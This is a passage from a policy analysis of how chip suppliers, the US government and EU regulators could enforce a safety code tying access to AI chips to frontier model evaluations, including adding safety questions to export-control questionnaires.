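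TSMC has little reason to enforce the code, since doing so might drive an important customer to Samsung or Intel. It would also have to rely on the code's inspectors to learn who had broken it. TSMC would plausibly enforce the code only if the American or Taiwanese government asked it to, in which case the government might as well enforce the code directly.

The US government could get suppliers to join the code without passing a general law. It could buy cloud computing only from companies whose chip suppliers are members, much as the new DNA policy uses research funding. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell to federal agencies and would have to take this seriously. BIS could also process export licences faster for members. That might appeal to Nvidia more than any threat, since delayed licences have cost it sales.

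The Trump administration shows no sign of wanting this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the administration's approach as corporate self-policing. The accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". But Crowell & Moring also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes outside evaluation of developers, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Under a common code, suppliers could use California-approved auditors instead of setting up their own system.

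European regulators already have more power. Stan reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers could treat a restriction by the Commission as a failure under the code, so they wouldn't have to make the judgement themselves. American developers and the White House would probably object to a European regulator deciding who gets American chips.

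### Adding safety questions to export checks

The November export rule already requires suppliers to find out who rents computing power in a foreign data centre, and how much. Suppliers could use the same questionnaire to ask whether any tenant exceeds the code's threshold, which evaluator tested that tenant's latest model, and whether that model passed. They would then confirm the answer with the evaluator. Answering these questions would take a few more hours of work for a data centre that has already identified its tenants and their owners. The main expense is the evaluation, which a developer that signed the accord has to pay for anyway.

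The weakness is that the export rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so suppliers would have to put the questions into their American contracts. The paperwork would be manageable, because suppliers deal with only a few dozen large cloud customers and server makers. But any of those customers could refuse if a competing supplier didn't ask the same questions.

The penalties differ too. A foreign data centre that hides a Chinese tenant risks losing its supply of American chips and being put on the Entity List. If it gave a false answer about a safety test, it would normally only be in breach of contract. BIS could change this by making the safety answers part of the licence application, because lying to the agency is an offence. BIS would probably need a new law first, given the doubts about its authority for the existing rule.
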